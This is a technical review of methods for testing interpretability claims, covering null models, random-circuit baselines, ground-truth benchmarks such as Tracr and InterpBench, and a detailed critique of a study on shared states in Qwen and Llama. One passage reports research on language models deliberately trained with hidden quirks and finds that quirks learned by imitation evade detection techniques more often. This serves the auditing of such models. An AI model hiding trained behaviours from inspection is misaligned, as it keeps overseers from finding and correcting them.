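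Other methods separate trained from random networks more clearly. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) describes a search for 175 features in the raw dimensions of three language models. On a scale where 0.5 is chance, the trained models scored between 0.76 and 0.84 and the random ones between 0.60 and 0.68. One random model had 11 features above the paper's threshold of 0.75, and the other two had none. The control used only one random version of each model, so the p-value could not go below 0.5, but the gap between trained and random scores is large.

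### Comparing circuits with random circuits

A network with random weights is a poor null model for most circuits because it can't do the task, so there is no performance for a circuit to reproduce. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) instead kept the trained network and drew random circuits from it, adding random paths from input to output until each circuit reached a chosen size.

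One test is whether a proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90 per cent of random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a significance threshold of 0.05, it has to beat at least 96 of them. The circuits for finding the indirect object and for comparing years in GPT-2 small passed even when the random circuits contained 90 per cent of the model's connections. Two circuits from smaller transformers, one for continuing repeated text and one for completing Python documentation, passed against random circuits 30 per cent the size of the model.

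So chance alone doesn't explain the performance of any of the four circuits. Yet Shi and colleagues could remove about half the connections from the circuit for comparing years, and about a fifth from the indirect-object circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. A circuit could outperform random ones and still contain many unneeded connections if a few of its connections were indispensable. Suppose there are ten indispensable connections, and a random circuit includes each one independently with a probability of one half. A random circuit will contain all ten only once in 1,024 draws on average. Any circuit that has all ten will therefore beat nearly every random one, however many useless connections it also has.

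Shi and colleagues also compared each circuit with an ideal one, using three stricter tests:

- The circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
- Once the circuit is gone, the rest of the model's performance should be statistically independent of the full model's.
- Each connection should matter more than one added at random.

Two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. The circuit for repeated text passed the second and third, the documentation circuit passed only the third, and the two GPT-2 circuits passed none. A pass means only that the researchers detected no departure from the ideal, and they did not measure how often the first two tests would miss one.

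### Choosing a null model

Each null model keeps some things fixed and destroys others, so the choice depends on the claim.

| Null model | What it preserves | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | Architecture and inputs | Does the result depend on training? |
| Random layers above trained embeddings | Also what the embeddings learned | Do the later layers add anything? |
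| Randomly rotated hidden states | Distances and linear readability | Are the individual neurons special? |
| Shuffled labels | Hidden states and label frequencies | Could the probe have fitted noise? |
| Partly trained network | Architecture and some of the learning | Does the structure appear along with the ability? |
| Random components, equal in number | The trained network | Do the chosen components matter more than others? |

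The wrong control can make a test useless. A linear probe can undo any rotation, so it should score the same on rotated states, and comparing the two scores cannot test whether a property is linearly readable. Shuffled labels are a weak control for a probe that memorises words, because shuffling gives the same word different labels in different places. Hewitt and Liang's control tasks avoid this problem. Comparisons with partly trained networks can show that a structure appears before the ability it is supposed to explain, as Li and Subramani found in OLMo-2.

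### Explanations that beat the same null

A result that beats every suitable null model can still have several explanations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives the example of a network that copies an input bit into two components, u and v, and outputs 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit with only u reproduces every answer when v is set to 0, and a circuit with only v does the same when u is set to 0. The circuit with both components also scores perfectly, so comparing the three with random circuits cannot show which is correct. Preferring small circuits makes this worse, because it rules out the correct circuit, which has both components, and leaves the other two tied.

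Further interventions can rule out incorrect circuits. If the input is 0 and an experimenter sets u to 1, the network outputs 1, but the circuit with only v predicts 0. Setting v to 1 rules out the circuit with only u in the same way. Adding interventions can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly, though in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish between them.

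The same limitation applies to networks A and B. With random weights, either network would give wrong answers, so both would easily outperform that null model, even though only A reuses its state. A null model for causal reuse must perform both operations as well as the network under study but keep a separate state for each, as B does.

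## What can be learned from networks whose mechanism is known?

The surest way to get a null model that keeps a separate state for each operation is to build one. A ground-truth network is one whose builders know its internal mechanism in advance. Such networks make it possible to measure how often a method gets the organisation wrong, which no experiment on an ordinary language model can do. Suppose a method labels networks as shared or not shared. Then

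false-positive rate = (non-shared networks labelled shared) / (all non-shared networks).

Nobody can compute this without knowing which networks are really non-shared. Agreement between methods can't replace that knowledge, because several methods can give the same wrong result. For example, editing along a probe's direction and comparing code lengths in ordinary runs both make network B look shared.

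Even when the correct answers are known, a small test set leaves a method's false-positive rate uncertain. A method with a rate of 14 per cent would make no errors on 20 non-shared networks about one time in 20. Ruling out a rate of 5 per cent with the same confidence takes 59 such networks with no errors.

### A chip that engineers fully understand

The best-known case for testing methods on understood systems comes from neuroscience. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard methods for studying brains to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They used a simulator that reproduces all 3,510 transistors, so they could record or remove any of them. As "behaviours", they studied the start-up of three video games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

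They first ablated each transistor in turn. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any one of the remaining 385 stopped only some of the games. The chip's transistors implement simple functions such as addition, and none is specialised for a game, so it would be wrong to call one of these 385 a "Donkey Kong transistor". A component can therefore pass a test of specificity while doing a general job that the other tasks happen not to use.

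Other methods gave similarly misleading results. Jonas and Kording show five of the transistors whose activity closely tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although none of the five is directly related to it. A statistical summary of all the transistors' activity picked up the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory, but did not reveal how the chip processes information. Another test measured whether past activity in one region helped to predict activity in another. It correctly suggested that the registers, which store values, influence the accumulator, which holds results, but for Pitfall it missed the influence in the opposite direction. Jonas and Kording could tell the correct findings from the incorrect ones only because they knew the chip's design.

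Jonas and Kording acknowledge that a chip differs greatly from a brain, and that the games they ran on it were poor tests because each one uses many functions at once. Removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Still, they ask how methods that cannot deal with a simple processor could be expected to work on a brain. Their doubt is reasonable, but the chip results don't prove that the methods fail on brains, since a method may rely on some property that brains have and chips lack.

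### Compiling a program into weights

One way to build a transformer with a known mechanism is to write the program first and then compile it into weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for programs written in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. Some operations change the value at each position separately, as an MLP block does. Others select certain positions and average the values there, as an attention head does.

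One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", it first marks each token 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, which gives 1, 0, 0, 1. At each position, it then averages the marks up to and including that position, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2.

To compile a program, Tracr determines which operations depend on which and what values each can produce. It translates each operation into an MLP block or an attention head from a hand-built library, and assigns these to layers in a workable order. It then gives every variable its own directions in the residual stream and fills in the weight matrices. For the program above, the stream has 14 numbers per position, of which twelve hold the input, one holds the mark and one holds the answer. One MLP block computes the mark and one attention head computes the average, while the network's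 other attention layer and MLP block do nothing. A researcher can therefore check a method's findings about this network against a complete description of how it works.

The mechanism of a compiled network is unusually easy to find because most of the weights and activations are zero and no two variables overlap. Lindner and colleagues made some of their networks more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped features that the program did not need and stored less important ones in superposition. But components that did nothing before compression still do nothing afterwards, so an interpretability method could score well just by ignoring them.

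### Training a network to follow a circuit

For *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead used gradient descent to train transformers that follow a chosen circuit. They assigned each variable in the circuit to a part of the network and, during training, made the same interchange interventions in both. Whenever the two gave different answers, training adjusted the network's weights.

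This alone is not enough, because it doesn't test the components that have no assigned variable. Suppose a network is meant to compute 3x + 2 in a single component, and it does, but two other components add x and −x to the output. These cancel, so every answer is right, and swapping the main component's value between inputs has the intended effect. But swapping the value of either of the other two alone changes the answer, so the main component is not the whole mechanism. Gupta and colleagues therefore also swapped the unassigned components during training and penalised any change in the output. They call this strict interchange intervention training.

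The collection, InterpBench, has 86 networks, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified version of the indirect-object circuit. In one example, a network's weight distribution looks much more like an ordinarily trained transformer's than the compiled version's does. A network's circuit is still known only relative to a type of ablation, as Miller and colleagues also found for compiled networks. Parts outside the circuit had little effect under resample or mean ablation, but some had an effect under zero ablation. The extra penalty only stops these parts from varying in ways that affect the answer, so they can still supply a constant that the network needs.

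### Scoring what a method finds

With an answer key, researchers can count two kinds of error separately:

precision = correct connections found / all connections found

recall = correct connections found / all connections in the true circuit.

Suppose a network has 100 connections, of which 10 form the circuit. A method returns 8 connections, 6 of which are in the circuit. Its precision is 75 per cent and its recall is 60 per cent. It classifies 94 of the 100 connections correctly, but this figure is uninformative because a method that returned nothing would classify 90 correctly.

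Many methods score each connection, and the researcher then chooses a threshold. Researchers often summarise the accuracy of these methods with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen connection in the circuit scores higher than a randomly chosen one outside it. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and a perfect method gives 1.

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods by AUROC on 16 networks. ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly outperformed subnetwork probing, which uses gradients to learn which components to keep. An earlier comparison, which relied mainly on circuits people had found by hand, did not show which of the two was better. EAP-IG, the gradient method that Li and Subramani used, was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC, while the simpler version without averaging did poorly.

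Gupta and colleagues describe their benchmark as a worst-case analysis, meaning that a method that fails on these small networks will not be reliable on large ones. But they found that gradients in the InterpBench networks were very small, possibly because training continued until the networks passed every intervention test. A gradient method might therefore fail on these networks because of their training, and do better on ordinary ones.

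*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) predicts each component's activations from those of earlier components, using a form of linear regression that favours few connections. On InterpBench, this method recovered circuits about as accurately as EAP and EAP-IG with a fraction of the computation. It uses only ordinary runs, so it cannot tell which of network B's two identical numbers the comparison reads. Its good score therefore suggests that such copies are rare in the benchmark. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) trains a circuit finder on networks with known circuits and tests it on 16 held-out cases.

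A more basic limitation of InterpBench for claims about reuse is that each network performs only one task. The scoring would also need to change if networks performed several. In network B, a method that returns both h1 and h2 for each operation has perfect precision and recall if a researcher pools the operations, but its precision falls to 50 per cent if she scores them separately, because each result includes a number that the operation does not read.

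### A benchmark with and without answers

The most extensive comparison of methods, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), mainly uses ordinary language models. One of its two tracks compares methods for finding the circuit behind a task. The other compares methods for finding where a model represents a particular variable, such as the carry in addition.

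The benchmark's tasks are finding the indirect object, two-digit arithmetic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the ARC science questions. The models are GPT-2 small, Qwen 2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma 2 (2 billion) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion). Mueller and colleagues also used the InterpBench approach to train one network to follow a known indirect-object circuit. This network is the only part of the benchmark with a known mechanism.

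For the ordinary models, the circuit track measures faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's connections. One of its scores is the average distance between the circuit's faithfulness and a perfect value of 1, so lower is better. The table gives some results for the indirect-object task.

| Method | Known circuit: AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2 small: distance (lower is better) | Qwen 2.5: distance (lower is better) |
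|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Patching each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| EAP | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.16 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| EAP-IG, averaging over activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.62 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with averaging over inputs generally works best across the tasks, but the results for the known circuit complicate this conclusion. Patching each connection gave the most faithful circuits in GPT-2 small but did worse than random scores at recovering the known circuit. The information flow routes method, which looks for similarity between one component's output and another's input, recovered the known circuit as well as the recommended method did, although its circuits in the ordinary models were far less faithful.

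A single network is too little evidence to overturn the ranking. Patching each connection was also slow, so the researchers ran it on fewer examples. But the disagreement shows that measuring faithfulness cannot replace checking against a known answer. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports the same problem in controlled experiments and among circuits that four automatic methods found on fourteen tasks. The worse of two circuits of equal size sometimes scored higher on faithfulness.

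In the other track, researchers propose a variable and use each method to find features that can play its role in interchange interventions. Distributed alignment search did best. For the variable that records the position of the right answer in Gemma's multiple-choice questions, it averaged 79 per cent across layers, compared with 56 per cent for selecting raw activations and 48 per cent for selecting sparse autoencoder latents. The comparison is useful for anyone who wants to control such a variable, but it favours a method that can construct its own directions to maximise the score.

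None of the models in this track has a known mechanism, which makes failures hard to interpret. For example, every method performed at chance on Gemma for the carry in addition. The methods may have missed a carry that the model uses, or the model may add without one.

### Known units in a language model

Another approach is to train on ordinary text but restrict the architecture so that some of the network's units are known. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer language model on short children's stories. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can contribute at a time. The block's output is therefore a sum of at most eight known directions, which is the structure that sparse autoencoders assume.

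When a sparse autoencoder had the right dictionary size and the right number of active latents, the average cosine similarity between each neuron's true output direction and the closest latent was only 0.465, where 1 would be perfect recovery. A transcoder, which learns to predict the block's output from its input, reached 0.709 and also did better in every other setting tested. Because the conditions were close to ideal for the autoencoder, this is strong evidence that reconstructing hidden states accurately does not guarantee finding the units that produced them.

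Korznikov and colleagues also trained an ordinary block with 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse ones. For each neuron in the smaller block, about 150 of the original neurons accounted for 80 per cent of its measured association. One neuron in the smaller block combined original neurons for body parts, verbs after "they" and expressions of time. Tasks may therefore share such a neuron without sharing information, just as the operations in network D share a number. Only the units inside the MLP blocks are known in advance here, not the algorithm the whole model uses to continue a story.

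### When the output ignores the imposed structure

A researcher can directly test claims about sharing by imposing the route that information takes. She might force all operations to read from one narrow bottleneck, or give each operation its own workspace, and then train the network on the same tasks. Ma and colleagues did this for the four organisations they compare, using sixteen small transformers as the test set. The advantage over InterpBench is that these networks differ in exactly the property being tested.

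But building a structure into a network does not ensure that the network uses it. Xun (2026), in *Causal Structure Is Inducible but Functionally Decoupled*, gave transformers a library of slots for storing causal facts, such as which variable affects which and in what direction. Each slot belonged to a type of evidence, and an extra training signal encouraged the network to send each kind of question to the matching slots. Information passed through the library to the rest of the network, which could therefore use what the slots contained.

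The intended organisation appeared in three new networks with 125 million parameters, where the match between slots and types of evidence was 13 to 15 standard deviations above what shuffled labels gave. Xun then made 150 edits to the stored facts, such as reversing the sign of a causal effect, and none changed the network's numerical answer by more than 0.0002. The slots' organisation helped to route questions, but the answers did not depend on the edited facts.

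The result covers one architecture and artificial data. Adjusting other numbers in the slots by gradient descent did change the answers, though the changes carried over poorly to new versions of the questions. Xun's experiment therefore does not show that the whole library was unused, but it does show that a builder's diagram can be the wrong standard for judging a method. A researcher who labelled such a network "shared" because all questions pass through one library would mark a method wrong for correctly reporting that the answers do not depend on the stored facts. Builders need to confirm by intervention that the imposed state drives each consumer, and that other parts cannot replace it, before they test anyone else's method.

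### Does the score carry over to other networks?

A threshold that gives few false positives on small networks may give more on larger ones, as it would have in Xun's controls. At 22.6 million parameters, networks without the extra training signal had no detectable match between slots and types. At 125 million, one kind of control network had a small match that reappeared when Xun trained it again. The larger networks also had more slots and types, so size may not be the cause.

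The training method matters even when models have the same size and behaviour. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) studied model organisms, which are language models deliberately trained to have a quirk. These models treated false facts about baking cakes as true, favoured Italian food or brought up submarines in conversations about the military. The researchers used seven training methods to make 61 models with about one billion parameters each, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk expressed it about equally often. They then tried to uncover the quirks with four interpretability techniques.

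The techniques' success varied widely between models with the same quirk, and no ranking of training methods held across quirks, techniques and base models. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers included them in the model's original training on preferred and rejected answers instead of adding them in a separate stage afterwards. Including them in the original training is probably closer to how unwanted behaviour arises in practice.

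The difference was largest for 96 additional models that learned a quirk only by imitating another model's answers. A technique that uses a second language model to answer questions about activations identified the quirk 16.3 per cent of the time in these models, compared with 41.1 per cent in models trained directly. Changing only the order of the training data made little difference, although the researchers tested this only for the cake quirk, which was already hard to detect.

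The experiment is good evidence against judging a method on networks from a single training recipe. It does not measure errors about circuits or shared states, because researchers know these models' behaviour but not the mechanism behind it. But if the recipe affects whether a method can detect a quirk, it could easily affect whether a method can detect how a network produces one. Szablewski and colleagues recommend testing each method on models from many recipes, including imitators, with the behaviour equally strong in each.

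### Can a benchmark replace ordinary scientific checks?

Interpretability researchers have debated how far to rely on networks whose mechanism is known. In much of machine learning, a public benchmark exposes weak ideas quickly, even when the statistics behind them are poor. Some researchers hope that these networks could do the same for interpretability. They argue that all doubts about a method would then reduce to the problem of making the test networks realistic enough.

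Critics reply that if builders train a network in a realistic way, they cannot be sure it learned the algorithm they expected. If they force it to learn a particular algorithm, either the algorithm or the training may be unrealistic. These critics still think the networks are worth building, but they don't think a better benchmark score can replace controls, replication and researchers' attempts to refute their own explanation.

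The objection seems right on present evidence. The small gradients in Gupta and colleagues' work are a side effect of forcing an algorithm on a network, and the unused facts in Xun's work show that an intended mechanism can fail to form. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) also notes the concern that results on synthetic benchmarks may not transfer to naturally trained transformers. Whether the test networks are realistic is an empirical question about the networks themselves, so the benchmark cannot settle it.

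Passing the test shows that a method can detect a certain kind of structure and reject the alternatives in the test set, in networks of that size and construction. If the alternatives were all like network B, passing gives no evidence about whether the method would reject a network like D. Passing also doesn't show that a large pretrained model has the structure.

When a method reports a shared state, the probability that the report is correct depends on how common shared states are in the model. Suppose the method detects 90 per cent of shared states and wrongly labels 10 per cent of the others as shared. If half of the candidate states are shared, 90 per cent of its positive reports are correct. If only one in ten is shared, then out of 100 candidates it correctly labels 9 as shared and wrongly labels another 9, so half of its positive reports are false. Researchers can estimate the two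 error rates on ground-truth networks, provided that the rates carry over to other models. They cannot use those networks to estimate how common shared states are in a model that nobody designed, because the builders choose how many of the test networks have shared states.

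## What does a study that combines the tests look like?

In July 2026, Ma and colleagues tried to establish causal reuse in two language models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Llama-3-8B, by combining most of the methods discussed so far. They asked whether several later operations on a text all read one compact state or each read a separate one.

The study's appendix explains why compression, control and natural use need separate tests. A short code may summarise a state in terms the network never uses, as one shared code does for network B. A patch may control the answer through a pathway that is inactive in ordinary runs, as in network C. Blocking a pathway can show that the network depends on it, but blocking almost any heavily used pathway does some damage. Each test therefore has its own controls, and the study uses networks with a known organisation to check whether the comparison of codes is biased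 towards sharing.

### Saving the state before choosing the question

The model reads a text describing a situation, such as the values held in a program's registers, and the researchers save the model's hidden state. They choose an operation only after saving the state, such as reporting a value, comparing two values or updating one. The saved state cannot contain the request, because the model had not yet received it. Ma and colleagues call this design forked futures, since one state leads to many continuations.

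For each operation k in a bank K, the model gives a probability distribution over answers y. The state's signature is the full set of these distributions:

σ_k(h) = p(y | text, k)

Σ(h) = {σ_k(h) : k in K}.

Two states count as equivalent if they have the same signature. Suppose x = 3 in two programs, but y is 1 in one and 4 in the other. The model should answer 3 in both cases when asked for x, but 4 in one and 7 in the other when asked for x + y, so the states differ. The researchers built pairs like this to stop an encoder from succeeding by storing only the current answer. They also described the same situation in different words, which should leave the signature unchanged.

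The distance between a state h and an approximation ĥ is

FSD(h, ĥ) = average over k of JS(σ_k(h), σ_k(ĥ)),

where FSD stands for future-signature distortion and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(P, Q) = ½·Σ P·log(P/M) + ½·Σ Q·log(Q/M), with M = (P + Q)/2.

JS divergence is 0 for identical distributions and log 2 (0.693 nats, or 1 bit) for distributions with no answers in common. If the model is certain of its answers, the two programs have a divergence of 0 for reporting x and log 2 for adding y, so their FSD over these two operations is half the maximum.

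The main experiments covered three families of tasks: relations between objects, program registers, and logical proofs. Each family had 16 operations for training and four withheld for testing. A new operation could always separate states that these operations do not, so any conclusion about sharing applies only to these operations. All the texts came from generators using structured templates, so they are very different from ordinary conversation.

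### Which code is shortest?

Ma and colleagues trained four encoders to compress the saved states, one for each organisation they distinguish (shared, local, mixed and distributed). The local encoder has one part for each type of operation, and the mixture encoder uses gates to choose among its parts. They then used a prequential code to measure how efficiently each encoder learned to predict signatures. The table gives the results for withheld operations, with code lengths in nats.

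| Encoder | Parts | Code length: Qwen | Code length: Llama | Mean FSD: Qwen | Mean FSD: Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared | 1 | 1.292 | 1.187 | 0.341 | 0.328 |
| Local | 6 | 1.508 | 1.481 | 0.343 | 0.331 |
| Mixture | 4 | 1.672 | 1.594 | 0.349 | 0.336 |
| Distributed | 16 | 1.981 | 1.863 | 0.352 | 0.339 |

The shared code is shorter than the nearest alternative by 0.216 nats on Qwen and 0.294 on Llama. It was still shorter, though by less, when the researchers trained the encoders on two model families and tested them on the third. All four encoders have nearly the same distortion, so the shared code isn't shorter merely because it discards more information.

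But the encoders may be equally poor. A distortion of 0.341 is about half the maximum if measured in nats and a third if measured in bits, so an approximation that gave completely different answers to that share of the questions would score about the same. Small differences in wording could also produce such a score, because the signature covers the model's entire vocabulary. Comparing 0.341 with the score of a code that ignores the input would show how much the encoders preserve.

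The distortion figures also conflict. An encoder is eligible only if its distortion stays below a limit in every family. The main results give 0.358 for the shared encoder's worst family on Qwen, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.341 to 0.372. In the supplement, the average for proofs is about 0.395, well above that interval.

The intervals for the code-length advantage, 0.161 to 0.278 on Qwen and 0.208 to 0.391 on Llama, come from resampling task families. Three families allow only ten combinations, and all three draws land on the lowest family 1 time in 27 (3.7 per cent). A 95 per cent interval therefore runs from the lowest family to the highest. The shared code had the advantage in every family tested, but the intervals are little evidence about other kinds of task.

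### Does the accounting decide the winner?

Ma and colleagues describe a complexity penalty of 0.02 per code dimension and 0.05 per gate. Every active code has 64 dimensions, so the penalty for dimensions alone should be 1.28 nats. That is more than the total length of the shared code for Llama, 1.187 nats, so the reported lengths cannot include the full penalty. The formula for code length omits the penalty.

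This matters most for the distributed encoder. Its 16 gates would add 0.8 nats, which is more than its deficit of 0.689 on Qwen and 0.676 on Llama. If the reported lengths include that full penalty, the distributed encoder would come out ahead without it. If the researchers spread the penalty over thousands of signatures, it would be negligible, and the deficit would have some other cause. According to the supplement, the shared code stays ahead over a broad range of penalties, but without the exact accounting it is hard to know what that range covers.

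The local encoder has no gates, so its deficit needs a different explanation. Its parts may have been too small. Mapping Qwen's 1,536 activations to 64 dimensions takes 98,304 weights, which matches the 98,000 reported for the shared encoder. Six such maps would take about 590,000 weights, but the local encoder also has 98,000. If its six parts split those weights evenly, each can map to only about 11 dimensions.

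The local encoder would also be at a disadvantage if every part were full size. If an encoder needs 100 examples before it predicts well, a single shared encoder needs 100 in total, while six separate ones need 600. The poor predictions made during this learning add to the prequential code length. The local encoder would be at a disadvantage even if the network contained six identical copies of the information, one for each type of operation, because a single encoder can learn from any one of them.

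The gap is almost as large on the training operations, at 0.209 for Qwen and 0.279 for Llama, so withholding operations does not explain it. The study also lacks a control network with random weights, which would show how much of the advantage comes from how the encoders learn.

### Sixteen networks with known answers

Ma and colleagues tested whether their method always favours sharing by training 16 small transformers, four with each type of organisation, and applying the method without giving it the labels. It correctly classified all the shared, mixture and distributed networks, but only two of the four local ones. It classified one of the other two as shared and the other as a mixture.

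A score of 14 out of 16 rules out a method that always answers "shared". However, the researchers had set a limit of 5 per cent for non-shared networks labelled as shared, and the method mislabelled 1 of 12, or 8.3 per cent. The exact 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 0.2 to 38.5 per cent, so twelve networks were too few to test the limit. Confirming it would take at least 59 non-shared networks with no errors.

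Pooling the 12 networks also makes the method look better than it is at telling shared codes from local ones. That distinction matters most because the local code was the closest rival to the shared one on Qwen and Llama. The method classified all four shared test networks as shared, but also one of the four local ones. If these rates are accurate, a "shared" verdict multiplies the odds of shared over local by four, which would take someone from even odds to 80 per cent confidence. But the rates come from only eight networks, and the interval for the local error rate alone is 0.6 to 81 per cent.

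According to the appendix, even a small systematic rate of such errors would require revising the method before interpreting real models. One error is not enough to tell whether the problem is systematic. Ma and colleagues mark this criterion as partly met and keep their conclusion about Qwen and Llama, but warn that the organisation it describes is only the best of those tested. It would have been better to test many more local networks first, especially as these transformers have only six layers and take little compute to train.

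The labels come from code lengths, so the test networks mainly check the compression test. Transplantation and path blocking are supposed to catch what compression misses, but the paper does not report whether they would have caught the local network that was wrongly labelled as shared.

### Transplanting a state

To test control, Ma and colleagues took the code from one run, the donor, and inserted it at the matching place in another, the base, leaving the rest of the hidden state unchanged. Suppose the base text says that A is left of B and B is left of C, while the donor text describes a different arrangement of D, E and F. After the insertion, the model's answer to a later question should follow the donor's arrangement without mentioning D, E or F, and unrelated facts about the base should stay the same.

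They scored three things:

- Target correctness is the share of transplants that produce the relation or update implied by the donor.
- Locality is the share of unrelated facts that stay as they were in the base.
- Copy preservation is 1 minus the rate at which names, numbers or other surface details leak from the donor.

| Code transplanted | Target correctness | Locality | Copy preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
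| Shared | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Local | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| Mixture | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Distributed | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.42 |

High locality makes it unlikely that the transplant overwrites everything the model knows about the base. Copy preservation addresses the possibility that the code carries the donor's words instead of the relation they describe. Both measures improve on a patching experiment that checks only whether the answer changes. The table implies an error rate of 12 per cent on unrelated facts and a copying rate of 15 per cent, but other figures in the supplement give about 4 and 3 per cent. The paper does not explain the difference.

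To compare donors, the researchers average the three scores. The shared code gets 0.88 with donors from the same family, 0.78 with donors from another family and 0.53 with random donors matched for the size of the change. The supplement describes transfer between families as "near random" in one place and as much weaker than transfer within families in another, although the scores alone suggest a modest decline.

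The averaging may explain the conflict. A transplant that did nothing would score 0 for target correctness but 1 for both locality and copy preservation, for an average of 0.67. With perfect scores on those two measures, target correctness could be as low as 0.34 and the average would still be 0.78. Ma and colleagues say that transplants between families often preserve the base text's facts but fail to produce the donor's answer. If such failures explain the conflict, the code works mainly within one kind of task, and only the separate scores could show how well it works across tasks.

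Another result is harder to reconcile with sharing. Ma and colleagues sorted transplants by the role (map, compose or reduce) of the donor's state and of the operation that reads it. Transplants scored 0.81 to 0.88 when the roles matched and mostly 0.00 to 0.06 when they did not. They take this as evidence against generic steering, because a patch that merely pushed the model towards some answer would also work when the roles differed.

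But a state that all three roles share should also work across roles. In network A, h1 from any run works equally well for reporting and comparing. Scores near zero are expected if each role has its own state, but also if the roles need different information. In the second case, the experiment doesn't test whether the roles share any information.

Another set of directions, J-space, works about as well as the shared code. Transplants using J-space, which the paper treats as a strong reference, succeeded about 82 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for the shared code. Latents from a sparse autoencoder or transcoder reached about 62 per cent, and random directions reached 41 per cent. These results are evidence that a region of the hidden state is special, but not that the shared code is the only way to describe it.

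### Blocking the routes

To test natural use, Ma and colleagues blocked paths from the layers that write the code to the layers that read it. They measured the mediated fraction, the share of an effect that disappears when a path is blocked. It averaged 0.749 across 25 paths aligned with the code and 0.150 across 25 control paths. The control paths spanned a similar number of layers, carried activations of similar size and responded about as easily to patching, so the comparison addresses the objection that any accessible path in the middle of the network would have produced a similar mediated fraction.

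The gap partly reflects how the researchers chose the paths. They kept a path only if blocking it reduced the effect and restoring the code brought the effect back. The control paths did not have to meet that condition. The researchers fixed the threshold on separate data, which protects against choosing paths that looked important by luck, but the study still compares paths already known to matter with paths that might not.

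It is also unclear whether the blocked effect starts with a change to the input or with an ablation or transplant. Blocking tests natural use only in the first case. The second is at least possible, because the paper refers to an "upstream effect" and combines blocking with ablation and restoration.

The evidence for reuse comes from blocking paths that lead to several consumers, which gave a mediated fraction of 0.714, against 0.138 for controls. This is the most relevant number in the study, but it is an average. The main writing layers have about four outgoing paths each, and four consumers could average 0.75 even if one were unaffected.

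None of these tests rules out an organisation like network B's, because a 64-dimensional code is easily large enough to hold a separate copy for each operation. The study still lacks a search inside the code for a smaller patch that changes only one operation. That search could be small, since only seven of the 64 dimensions had effects that survived correction for multiple tests.

### What later studies add

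No independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (2026), a paper on groups of language models, describes the method as related work without retesting it. *Latent Assembly* (Chen, Zhang and Feng, 2026) also cites the study, and its own experiments are relevant to some of the study's gaps.

Chen and colleagues checked their test of natural use on pairs of compiled transformers that behave identically. In one network of each pair, a later computation reads a particular state, while in the other it reads a duplicate of that state. Altering the original state produced the intended change in 64 of 64 cases when the computation read the original and in none of 64 when it read the duplicate, so the test can distinguish a used copy from an unused one.

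They also found a state in ordinary language models that looks reusable. Each prompt contained a table of people with their jobs, cities and other details. In one run, the model had to give the job of the first person listed, Alice. The researchers moved the intermediate state from that run into another, which had a different table and asked for Bob's city. The model gave Alice's city from the new table. It should have given her job if the state held that job, so the state seems to indicate which record to read. This happened every time in Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-4-12B and 83 per cent of the time in Llama-3.1-8B.

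The researchers fitted one version of this reference only on questions about cities, and it also let Qwen and Gemma retrieve jobs and ages. Success rates ranged from 79 to 98 per cent across the kinds of value. The answer changes with both the record and the question, so this result is more specific evidence of shared content than an average transplantation score, though it concerns one simple kind of lookup.

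The evidence that the models use such states naturally is weaker than it looks. For three operations in Qwen and Gemma (looking up, adding and comparing), Chen and colleagues took two prompts with different answers and swapped only the small subspace they had identified. The model switched to the other prompt's answer 89 to 99 per cent of the time. When they swapped everything else instead, it switched at most 0.6 per cent of the time.

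Network C would give the same pattern. Swapping its value along the misleading direction changes both answers. Swapping in everything else from a run with z = 1 to a run with z = 0 gives (1, 1, −0.5, 0.5). Both copies of z have changed, but the activity in h3 flips the answers back, so it looks as if nothing outside the direction matters. Chen and colleagues worked in the residual stream, where such directions are probably less common than inside MLP blocks, but the pair of swaps doesn't rule them out.

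Their results across tasks support a limit on sharing that Ma and colleagues also accept. Moving a raw state from one operation to another in a different task never worked. After the researchers fitted a translation for each operation on its own task, the receiving operation gave the right result 84 to 95 per cent of the time. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) reports a milder limit for addition and subtraction in text and images. The internal states play the same causal role in all four conditions, but copying them directly from one condition to another recovers only 45.5 per cent of the effect.

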